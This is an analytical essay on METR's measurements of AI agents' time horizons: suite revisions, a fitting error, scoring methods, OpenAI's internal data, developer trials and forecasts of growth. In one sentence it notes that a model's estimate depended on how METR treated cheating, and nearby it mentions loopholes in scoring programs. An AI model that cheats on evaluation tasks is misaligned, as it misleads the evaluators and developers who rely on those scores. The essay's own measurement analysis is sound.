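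METR then recalculated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. It left out some models that were no longer available and others that had been well behind the leaders when they came out. The table gives some of the results in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
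| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

Time-horizon estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made progress look faster. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance, and to a lesser extent to its new software for hosting the tasks. The software can't explain the lower estimate for the March 2023 version of GPT-4, because METR had run that model on the old system.

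All but one of the new estimates in the table fall within the old confidence intervals. Those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, but about two thirds of the tasks in the new suite came from the old one, so the agreement is less reassuring than it would be if every task were new. GPT-5's estimate changed by 55%, which is large given how much of the test stayed the same.

Adding more long tasks narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, as METR wanted. Its upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. GPT-5's interval, measured as the ratio of its upper limit to its lower one, stayed about the same width because the old suite already had enough tasks that GPT-5 failed.

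The improvement lasted about three weeks. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated its 50% time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to 98 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated and called for still longer tasks.

### A mistake in the curve fitting

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected an error that had been in its calculations all along. Its software was supposed to find, for each model, the curve that made the observed results most likely. According to a note that METR published later that month, the software had instead been maximizing

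*10 × L − β²*

where L measures how well the curve fits the results and β is its slope. The second term penalizes steep curves. Statisticians call such a penalty regularization and often add one deliberately, to stop a formula from following random quirks in the data. In this case there was no good reason to prefer flatter curves, and the penalty made all of them slightly too shallow.

The effect of this flattening depended on where a model's time horizon fell in the suite. For a strong model, most results were successes on tasks shorter than its time horizon. A flatter curve through those results falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimate was too high. For a weak model, most results were failures on longer tasks, and the flattening made the estimate too low. The 80% time horizons were generally too short for all models.

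METR fixed the problem by replacing the 10 with 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The 50% time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less. The change lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to just under 12. Cotra didn't take the 12 hours literally, and wrote that it had become very hard to tell levels of capability apart in this range.

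### How much do the other choices matter?

The error raised the question of what else in the calculation might be affecting the results. METR's March note goes through the main choices and recalculates the time horizons with reasonable alternatives:

| Choice or source of error | Effect on recent models' 50% time horizons | Effect on their 80% time horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Also large |
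| Using a different success curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Leaving out public tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 | Down for most recent models |
| Correcting for random error in human times | Down by about 30% (possibly 0–60%) | Up by about 20% (possibly 0–50%) |
| Rating no task above eight hours | Down by 10–15% | Smaller change |
| Weighting all tasks equally, or dropping the one-step tasks | Less than 10% | Less than 10% |

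The choice of curve matters because METR's fitting method heavily penalizes a curve for results it rated very unlikely. The method scores a curve by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities the curve gave to the actual results. A failure at the time horizon, where the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, lowers the score by 0.69 points. A failure on a trivial task, where it predicts 99.9%, lowers the score by 6.9 points, as much as ten failures at the time horizon. The easiest way to reduce that penalty is to flatten the curve, which raises the predicted failure rate on trivial tasks. Flattening also raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks, and the suite has no tasks beyond 30 hours to test that prediction.

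METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. Some allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. Others minimize the squared difference between the predicted and actual success rates, so that a surprising failure has less influence. A few use no formula and average a model's results on tasks of similar length. Across these methods, Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% time horizon by a factor of about 2. The estimates for most other models varied less.

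METR's figures imply that the best predictor, the logistic curve with the same slope for every model, gives Opus 4.6 a 50% time horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, roughly 30% below the published value. There is a good case for a shared slope, because estimating a separate one for each model adds noise that has a large effect on the time horizon near the end of the suite. But a shared slope assumes that every model's success rate falls equally fast as tasks get longer, so METR would miss a real improvement in how well models handle length.

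About 15% of the tasks are public, and excluding them makes little difference to most models' time horizons. Opus 4.6's time horizon is much lower without its RE-Bench successes, but METR doesn't conclude that the lower figure is better. It explains that a few tasks can have this much influence when a model's time horizon is near the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

Random error in the human times is harder to deal with, because nobody knows the true times. METR tried capping every rating at eight hours, since it was fairly confident that several tasks were at least that long. Some models still had 50% time horizons above eight hours, which METR took as a sign that badly inflated ratings were not responsible for the long time horizons. Those horizons were also longer than any task in this version of the data, so they came entirely from extending the curve.

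The other approach was to add more random error and work backwards to an estimate without any. METR combined this correction with several of the curves for Opus 4.6, which gave the following 50% time horizons:

| Curve | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic that never exceeds 99.5% | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Logistic with the same slope for every model | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
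| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

Before the correction, these four curves gave estimates between about 8 and 12 hours using all the tasks. After it, they differ by only about an hour, so much of their disagreement may come from how they respond to errors in the human times. METR also tried smoothing the success rates without assuming a formula, but this gave no usable 50% time horizon because, with random error added, the smoothed curve sometimes never crossed 50%.

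These corrected figures are very uncertain. When METR added as much random error as it thought the data already contained, the figure for Opus 4.6 rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. The note also lists improvements that METR had not yet made, such as accounting for baseliners who failed. Going by ErnestScribbler's later analysis, accounting for those failures would bring the standard corrected figure of 7 hours 38 minutes back up to around 10 or 11 hours.

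METR concluded that reasonable alternative analysis choices generally leave an estimate inside its confidence interval, and that the selection of tasks is a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. Both points seem right for each choice on its own. But most of the changes METR tried lower the 50% time horizons of recent models, and together they bring the estimate for Opus 4.6 to the very bottom of its interval. These checks make a value below the original estimate of 12 hours look more likely, although the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours suggests that the true value could easily be much higher.

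### Beyond 16 hours

METR kept using the January suite that spring, adding GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. On 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR posted a notice that the suite's measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. That limit is a little over half the length of the longest tasks, which makes sense because estimating a 50% time horizon requires tasks much longer than the horizon as well as shorter ones.

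An estimate under 16 hours could also be unreliable. The June estimate of 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended on how METR treated cheating.

In its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) instead tested the model on five tasks, with access for ten working days before its release. It wanted to judge whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. One task was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible.

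A competition like this has no pass mark, so a model can keep improving its score after it has overtaken most people. That makes the task much slower to saturate than a pass-or-fail task. But the score is a training time, and nobody can convert it into hours of human labor without records of how long people worked to reach each score. Five tasks are also far too few to fit a success curve.

### The November 2026 suite

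In late 2025, a METR staff member warned that the organization might not be confident enough to report a time horizon for the leading models by the end of 2026, because it had too few tasks longer than eight hours and its plans for getting more might all fail.

The 20 November update restored the measure with the longer and more open-ended tasks that Newsroom America describes. Faisal reports a time horizon of a work week, or roughly 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra. The old suite could not have supported that figure, since its longest tasks took about 30 hours and METR didn't trust its measurements above 16 hours. If a suite needs tasks about twice as long as the time horizon it measures, as the old limit implies, a 40-hour time horizon requires tasks of about 75 hours or more.

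In the title of their report, Kinniment and colleagues describe AI capabilities as "improving rapidly" but also "getting harder to measure". Adding longer tasks avoids having to extend a curve into a range without data, but it doesn't make the hours on the scale more accurate, because any error shared by the estimated human times still carries over into the time horizon.

Open-ended tasks are also harder to score, since METR's curve requires every attempt to be marked as a success or failure. A program can check whether code passes a test, but a person has to decide whether a piece of research is good enough, and a stricter judge will produce a shorter time horizon.

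### Can longer suites keep up?

The cost of timing people rises in proportion to task length. At the engineer's salary that Kwa and colleagues used, two successful human attempts at each of 31 tasks of about 40 hours would cost about $360,000. If time horizons double every four months, the equivalent tasks a year later would be eight times as long and would cost about $2.8 million. Using 140 tasks of that length, enough to estimate the time horizon to within a factor of about 1.5, would cost about $13 million.

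Failed attempts would add to this, and so would creating the tasks and, judging by the January revision, maintaining them. A broken scoring program or an overlooked loophole also does more damage in a suite with few long tasks, because each one affects the result so much.

These sums are large for a nonprofit but small compared with what AI companies spend on training models. If money were the only obstacle, the companies or governments that rely on the results could pay for suites of longer tasks.

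Calendar time is a harder limit. If the leading models' time horizon started at 40 hours and doubled every four months, it would reach about 680 hours, or four months of full-time work, in about 16 months. After that, the time horizon would double before a person could finish a single task of that length. METR could start timing people early, on tasks far beyond what current models can do, but that would only help for a while. At the same rate, models would reach three-year tasks in about two and a half years, before a person who started one today could finish it.

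Evaluators could avoid the wait by using projects that people have already completed, as the Remote Labor Index does with freelance work. A company's records might show that a piece of software took one engineer six months, but they seldom separate the hours spent on one task from the engineer's other work. The finished product may also be in the models' training data, and projects that long may not count as single tasks under METR's definition.

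METR could instead rely on estimated times for nearly all the longest tasks, which is much cheaper. Timing people on even a small sample of these tasks could still show whether the estimates are consistently too high or too low.

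## Do long time horizons carry over to real work?

For most of METR's tasks, a program decides whether the agent has succeeded, which METR calls algorithmic scoring. In holistic scoring, an expert judges whether the whole result is usable. At work, a colleague or customer judges the result, and they may reject code that does what they asked because it is hard to read or has no documentation. If experts reject much of the work that passes automatic tests, an agent's time horizon will be longer than the tasks an employer could hand over to it.

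### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (2025) applied both kinds of scoring to the same work. It used 18 issues, meaning requests for a fix or a new feature, from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue, averaging 1.3 hours, and had written tests for their solutions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same issues in a basic scaffold without seeing those tests.

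The model passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. This is roughly the success rate expected from its 50% time horizon of about an hour on METR's own suite. The real issues were no harder than benchmark tasks of the same length when scored algorithmically.

METR staff then reviewed 15 of the solutions by hand to see whether a maintainer could merge them into the project without much extra work. None met that standard. Eleven had failed the maintainers' tests. The other four had passed, but all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting rules, and one had an error in its main function that the maintainers' tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make these four usable, about a third of the time the maintainers had needed to do the work themselves.

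Four solutions are too few to show that passing code is never usable. Even if maintainers could merge half of such solutions, all four in a sample would be unmergeable about 6% of the time. The reviewers were not the projects' maintainers, and both projects have stricter standards than much commercial software. METR spent only a few hours on the agent's instructions, and a reminder to write documentation might have fixed some of the faults. But most of the solutions had at least four of the five kinds of fault METR looked for, so one reminder would rarely have been enough.

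In a larger study from March 2026, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software repairs, to review 296 AI-written solutions to 95 issues. Five models wrote the solutions, from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all the solutions had passed the benchmark's tests. METR counted those that failed the tests as failures without a review, after a small check found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid solution on only one of 27 issues.

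The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR didn't tell them who or what had written it. They also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted years before. They approved only 68% of these, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower under the maintainers' review than under the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests. Some of these had only poor style, but others didn't fix the problem or broke something else. The repairs were also small, with accepted human solutions changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in METR's 2025 study.

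METR also calculated 50% time horizons under each standard:

| Model | Benchmark's tests | Maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

The stricter standard shortens the time horizons by much more than half. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a moderate drop in the overall success rate greatly shortens the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The time horizons in minutes are rough, because SWE-bench's estimates of human time are crude and its tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. The maintainers also rejected a third of the human code, so a time horizon based on their raw decisions would be short even for a model that wrote code as well as people do.

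Forecasts depend on whether this gap is growing. Scores based on maintainers' decisions rose by about 10 percentage points a year less than benchmark scores, but the difference largely disappeared when METR looked only at models that had been the best of their time. If the sixfold gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed constant, it would equal about 2.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, models would produce work that maintainers would accept less than a year after producing work of the same length that passes tests.

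METR doesn't claim the models couldn't have written acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments from a maintainer and revises. Better instructions might also have helped. The study shows that a benchmark score overstates how much finished work an agent produces without feedback.

### Work that has no automatic test

Holistic scoring is the only option for tasks where nobody can write a test for good work. METR included such tasks in its November 2026 update because much of AI research depends on judgment. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments, and METR compared them with humans.

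METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. This is a demanding test, since the people scoring the designs know what their organization needs. The result also shows little about how far the models fell short, because a design that needs another day's work and one that makes no sense both count as not useful. Comparing the result with those of skilled people outside METR who had the same instructions would make it easier to interpret.

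Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which requires recognizing good work rather than producing it. This could affect how quickly AI improves at other open-ended work, because developers could use a language model as the judge in reinforcement learning when a program can't check the work. In its 2025 comparison, METR suggested that if such judges worked well, the gap between algorithmic and holistic scoring would be less likely to be a lasting barrier. A model that judges arguments worse than people do would give poor feedback for training in philosophy, though its feedback might still be good enough to train a model to write documentation.

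Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who took part in the experiment where agents spent six days on unpublished research questions, welcomed METR's more open-ended tests. He was not surprised that the models fell short, and said much more research was needed to understand their abilities on such work.

### What AI companies measure in their own research

AI companies can test agents on real work without building a benchmark, because their researchers use agents all day and the software keeps a record. OpenAI has published two reports based on such records. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) explains the method. OpenAI groups tasks by how long it estimates they would take a person, and an AI agent classifies whether each one succeeded. The results leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

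OpenAI published a follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed an estimated 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The estimate counts only tasks the agents finished without human help.

If the success curve is as steep as the one METR fitted to GPT-5, OpenAI's internal 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50% time horizon of a little over two hours. GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon on METR's November 2026 suite was about 40 hours. That gap of nearly twentyfold is too large to ignore, although the comparison is loose because the internal figure covers whichever agents OpenAI's researchers were using.

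Human help may explain part of this. The September report says that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. If OpenAI had counted those tasks as successes in the later figures, the success rate would have been much higher. A researcher may also intervene because an early result has changed what they want, rather than because the agent is failing, which can't happen in a benchmark with fixed instructions. But an agent that needs help every few hours takes up someone's attention, so unaided success is the better measure of how much work a company can hand over completely.

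In the same September report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with the data on interventions, because OpenAI defines the intern as working under human direction. Claiming a multi-day time horizon would be stronger, since an agent can contribute to a three-day task without being able to finish half of such tasks alone.

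The classifier also adds uncertainty because it can judge success only from the records. The tasks it leaves out as uncertain are probably not typical. Agents tend to do best on work with clear results, so removing unclear cases may make them look more successful than they are. The estimated human times are also more likely to be wrong than METR's timed attempts, although METR relies on estimates for many of its longest tasks too.

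### How the mix of tasks changes the result

Agents' success varies as much with the kind of work as with its length. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. The overall success rate would be 52% if researchers delegated equal numbers of the two kinds of task, and 61% if they delegated twice as many checks as coding tasks, even though the agents had not improved at either.

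This could matter for the rise from 23% to 46%, because OpenAI's researchers have changed what they delegate. The September report sorted agents' output using Epoch AI's list of AI research activities. In January 2026, most of the output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every kind of work had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a very small share.

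But researchers had also begun to delegate longer and higher-level tasks. A researcher who sees an agent handle a clear three-hour job will probably try a vaguer one next, which lowers the success rate even as the agent gets better. METR avoids both problems by giving every model the same tasks. OpenAI's data describe real work, but that work differed between March and October.

Other signs at OpenAI suggest that agents were doing something useful. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of the main internal channels. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for people with broken experiments, and one team ended them to work on other improvements. By mid-August, the research organization's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day at OpenAI's public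 prices. None of this measures how much faster the research went. An agent can run for eight hours without completing anything, and OpenAI points out that the parts of research that agents can't do will become the new bottlenecks.

Less comparable information is available about Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence and, according to Newsroom America, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore can't tell how well Anthropic's agents do on tasks of a given length, or whether doubling the pace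 would require them to complete long tasks alone.

### Are the time horizons far too long?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses the company data to argue that popular forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. He compares OpenAI's figures, and similar ones Google published for its Gemini 4 Argon model, with time horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons for matching models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's.

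Naam also estimated that the best models had an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours as of 1 September 2026. That was 133 times his central estimate for work inside OpenAI, about 12 minutes, and 177 times his estimate for Google, about 9 minutes. The projections in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, were also far too long, at 111 and 114 times the companies' figures.

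Naam's explanation is that benchmarks favor clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to score them, while real work is messier. He credits METR with working to close this gap.

The long time horizons in this comparison are Naam's estimates rather than METR measurements, inferred from benchmark scores using the relationship between ECI and the time horizons of earlier models. Such predictions have often been within a factor of two of the measured value for 50% time horizons of a few hours, but for most of 2026, METR had no reliable measurements above 16 hours to confirm that the relationship held for stronger models.

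Naam's estimate for the best models looks about three times too long when compared with METR's November results. An 80% time horizon is typically four to six times shorter than a 50% one, so his 26.7 hours at 80% would mean at least 100 hours at 50%. In METR's results, GPT-6 Astra, one of the leading models, had a 50% horizon of only about 40 hours. The ratios of 133 and 177 also look too large for the same reason.

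The ratio of 33 holds up better. If GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon is 40 hours, its 80% time horizon should be around 7 to 10 hours, which is 33 to 50 times OpenAI's internal figure of 12 minutes. It could be only about 4 hours, since the 80% time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were about a tenth of their 50% ones, but that is still 20 times OpenAI's figure. So the gap remains large when a measured value replaces the inferred ones. Naam also considers the objection that the gap is due to Anthropic being far ahead, but that can't explain it here because the measured value is for an OpenAI model.

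A more serious objection is that some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible. An agent can't recover deleted data, make a bad research idea work, or finish a job that needs permissions it doesn't have. METR checks that its tasks are possible, usually by having a person complete them, but nobody does this for the requests that OpenAI's researchers give an agent.

Even a modest share of impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% time horizon. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With GPT-5's slope, this shortens its 80% time horizon by a factor of about 5.5. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can have an 80% time horizon. The same 15% would shorten GPT-5's 50% time horizon by a factor of only about 1.5. The nearly twentyfold gap at 50% is therefore a fairer estimate of the difference between benchmark and workplace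 than Naam's factor of 33, and impossible tasks would explain only a small part of it.

Errors in the estimated human times have a similar effect. If some tasks in the 15-minute group would take a person three hours, agents will fail more of the supposedly short tasks, and the success rate may reach 80% only for tasks with very low estimates. METR's data have this problem too, but an AI's quick estimate from a work log is likely to be less accurate than a timed attempt.

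Whose time is measured may matter most. METR measures how long tasks take skilled people who have never seen the project before. In METR's small comparison on its own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. OpenAI's September report says only that its estimates are the time a human would take. If they reflect how long OpenAI's own researchers would need, two hours of their work could take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours, and most of the gap would disappear. The contractor figures come from only four issues, so this is only a possibility, and the estimates shouldn't be adjusted on that basis. OpenAI could test it by timing both its own staff and outsiders on a sample of the delegated tasks.

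Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and their choices can bias the comparison in either direction. If they keep the work that agents are bad at, the company data overstate how well agents would do on research as a whole. If they do the easy jobs themselves because writing instructions would take longer, the data understate it. People also hand over more difficult work as they come to trust agents more. These choices could change the size of the gap considerably, but it is hard to say which effect is larger without knowing what researchers kept for themselves.

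Naam is right that a company can't take METR's 80% time horizon as the length of task it can hand to an agent with an 80% chance of success. His stronger claim, that the charts are also wrong about growth, has less support. He points out that OpenAI's internal 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But that is a short period, and impossible tasks and bad time estimates distort the 80% figure more than the others. If success falls with task length as steeply as it does for GPT-5, the rise from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks means the time horizon doubled almost twice in seven months, or about once every four months. Faisal gives METR's latest doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. The change in OpenAI's task mix makes this agreement weaker evidence, but the company's figures don't clearly show slower progress than METR's.

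### Do programmers get faster?

Most people who use AI at work give it instructions, read the result and correct it. The time they save depends on how long these steps take, as well as on what the AI can do by itself.

METR tested this in a randomized trial from February to June 2025. Experienced developers listed tasks they planned to do on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. In a summary of the trial, METR (2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. The developers believed AI was making them faster.

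The result surprised METR because Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had a time horizon of about an hour, and many of the tasks took about that long. METR compared scoring methods partly to explain this, using issues from two of the projects in the trial. Code that passes the tests but still needs documentation and cleanup saves less time than you would expect from its score.

Repair work is probably only part of the explanation. METR estimated that fixing the agent's solutions, including those that failed the tests, would take 42 minutes on average, while the maintainers took 78 minutes to do the work from scratch. If fixing the code were the only work involved, starting from the agent's version would have saved almost half the time. The estimates may have been too low, and they don't include the time developers spend writing instructions or waiting for output. They also describe an agent that works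 alone, whereas developers in the trial could use AI however they liked.

The developers' knowledge of their own projects also makes the slowdown less surprising. If a maintainer needs only 3 to 12 minutes for work that takes a contractor an hour, an AI that could do about half of the tasks that take a contractor an hour would have been little help on a job that took a maintainer an hour. Programmers new to a project might have benefited much more.

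The 19% figure now describes tools that are more than a year old. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published the results in February 2026:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
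| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both new intervals include zero effect. METR nevertheless thought that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding developers up, and that the true benefit was larger than these estimates.

The main reason was that people who benefited most from AI had become unwilling to work without it. More developers declined to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some developers too. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

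Leaving out tasks like these can hide most of the benefit. Suppose ten tasks would each take the same time without AI. AI saves 10% of the time on seven of them and 90% on the other three, but the developer submits only the seven. The trial would find a saving of 10%, when the true saving is 34%. METR believed such choices affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the error. But the missing developers were the heaviest users of AI, whose results would have been the most interesting.

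Even on the tasks developers did submit, working time had become harder to measure. Some ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while waiting, so they couldn't easily say how long each task had taken. Some were less likely to finish tasks on which they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of them. Others said the quality of their work, such as the amount of testing or documentation, depended on whether they could use AI. Comparing hours doesn't capture these differences in quality or show whether the tasks people choose to do with AI are worth as much as those they would otherwise have done.

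METR has proposed several ways to redesign the trial. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to work without AI for a while. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop them from holding any back, but the tasks would no longer be ones the developers had chosen for their own projects. Having each developer work either always or never with AI would remove the choice between tasks, but make it even harder to recruit people who rely on AI. METR has also looked at estimating time savings from the transcripts of coding agents, according to its February 2026 progress report. That avoids asking anyone to give up AI, but someone has to estimate how long the same work would have taken without it.

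## How far can the trend be extrapolated?

People extend the trend line on METR's chart to predict when AI will do tasks that take a person months. METR has more confidence in the slope of that line than in any one model's time horizon. But its estimates of the doubling time range from about three to seven months, depending on which years and tasks they cover.

### How the doubling time has changed

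| Task suite | Models released | Doubling time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as of March 2025 | Since 2019 | 207 days | 166–240 |
| Original, with later models | Since 2019 | 196 days | 162–223 |
| Original | Since 2023 | 165 days | 129–211 |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 107–161 |
| Original | Since 2024 | 109 days | not given |
| January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | not given |
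| November 2026 | Recent models | about 110 days (3.6 months) | not given |

The widely quoted doubling time of seven months comes from models released between 2019 and early 2025. Kwa and colleagues already thought that growth might have sped up in 2024. Time horizons grow about 3.4-fold in a year if they double every 207 days, tenfold if they double every 110 days, and seventeenfold if they double every 89 days.

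The January 2026 suite did not provide a fresh test of the long-run rate, because METR did not rerun any models from before 2023. It combined the new results with its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and again got a doubling time of 196 days, although a straight line fitted slightly less well. The recent rates come from few models. METR remeasured 14, of which 11 had been the best of their time, and some of those 11 were from 2023.

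Others using METR's data also saw growth speeding up. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 135 days for 2025 so far, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He had thought a big expansion of reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour time horizon by that summer, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

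The latest figure is 3.6 months, which Faisal cites from The Information's report on the November 2026 update. METR had changed the tasks again, so the increase from 89 days doesn't show that growth slowed. A rough check gives a similar doubling time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and GPT-6 Astra had one of about 40 hours some 20 months later. That is 5.3 doublings, or one every 3.8 months.

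Over shorter periods, the rate depends heavily on the time horizon assigned to the earlier model. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about eight months before GPT-6 Astra. With METR's published time horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, the doubling time between the two models is 4.6 months. With the 8 hours 20 minutes implied by METR's best-predicting curve, it is 3.5 months. Whether progress appears to have slowed in 2026 can therefore depend on which estimate is used.

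### When would AI reach a month-long task?

Forecasters often ask when the 50% time horizon will reach one month of full-time work, or 167 hours. If growth is exponential, the wait is

*time needed = d × log₂(167 / h)*

where d is the doubling time and h is the current time horizon in hours. The table applies this to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025, which leaves 7.4 doublings, and to the 40 hours METR reported on 20 November 2026, which leaves 2.1.

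| Doubling time | From 1 hour in February 2025 | From 40 hours in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | May 2029 | January 2028 |
| 131 days | October 2027 | August 2027 |
| 110 days | May 2027 | July 2027 |
| 89 days | December 2026 | May 2027 |

In early 2025, the choice of rate changed the date by almost two and a half years. It now changes the date by eight months, because so few doublings remain. The dates also depend on the starting value. If GPT-6 Astra's true time horizon is only 20 hours, every date in the last column becomes one doubling time later.

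These dates are for a 50% success rate on METR's tasks. An 80% time horizon is typically four to six times shorter, so at 3.6 months per doubling it would reach the one-month mark seven to nine months later. Part of the discrepancy Naam pointed out is the nearly twentyfold gap between METR's results and OpenAI's internal record, which equals about 16 months of growth at that rate.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

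In March 2025, METR wrote that if the six-year trend continued for another two to four years, general-purpose agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks. Agents reached a work-week time horizon after 20 months, slightly before the start of that range. But the prediction covered a wider range of tasks than the measurement, and the November results for work that requires judgment were poor. METR had also said that the true rate was between one and four doublings a year, and the current rate of about 3.3 is near the top of that range.

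The 2025 paper's projection for month-long tasks now looks too late. It extended the long-run trend to a date of about 2030, which Thomas Kwa, its first author, still stood by in January 2026. But the time horizon needs only 2.1 more doublings to reach one month, so AI would get there before 2030 unless the doubling time rose to more than 18 months. At the 2025 paper's rate, the time horizon would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to between 8 and 9 hours by November 2026, about a fifth of what METR found.

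Ajeya Cotra published a forecast on 14 January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case the faster recent rate continued. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours.

Seven weeks later, she wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had reached a time horizon of about 12 hours and had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. She now guessed that, if anyone could measure it, the time horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year.

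In November METR reported 40 hours, which is at the top of Cotra's January range and less than half of her March guess. Her January forecast was too low, but she seems to have overcorrected in March. Going from 12 hours to 100 in ten months would have required a doubling every 3.3 months, and the 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The comparison isn't exact, because she was predicting results on tasks like those in the old suite.

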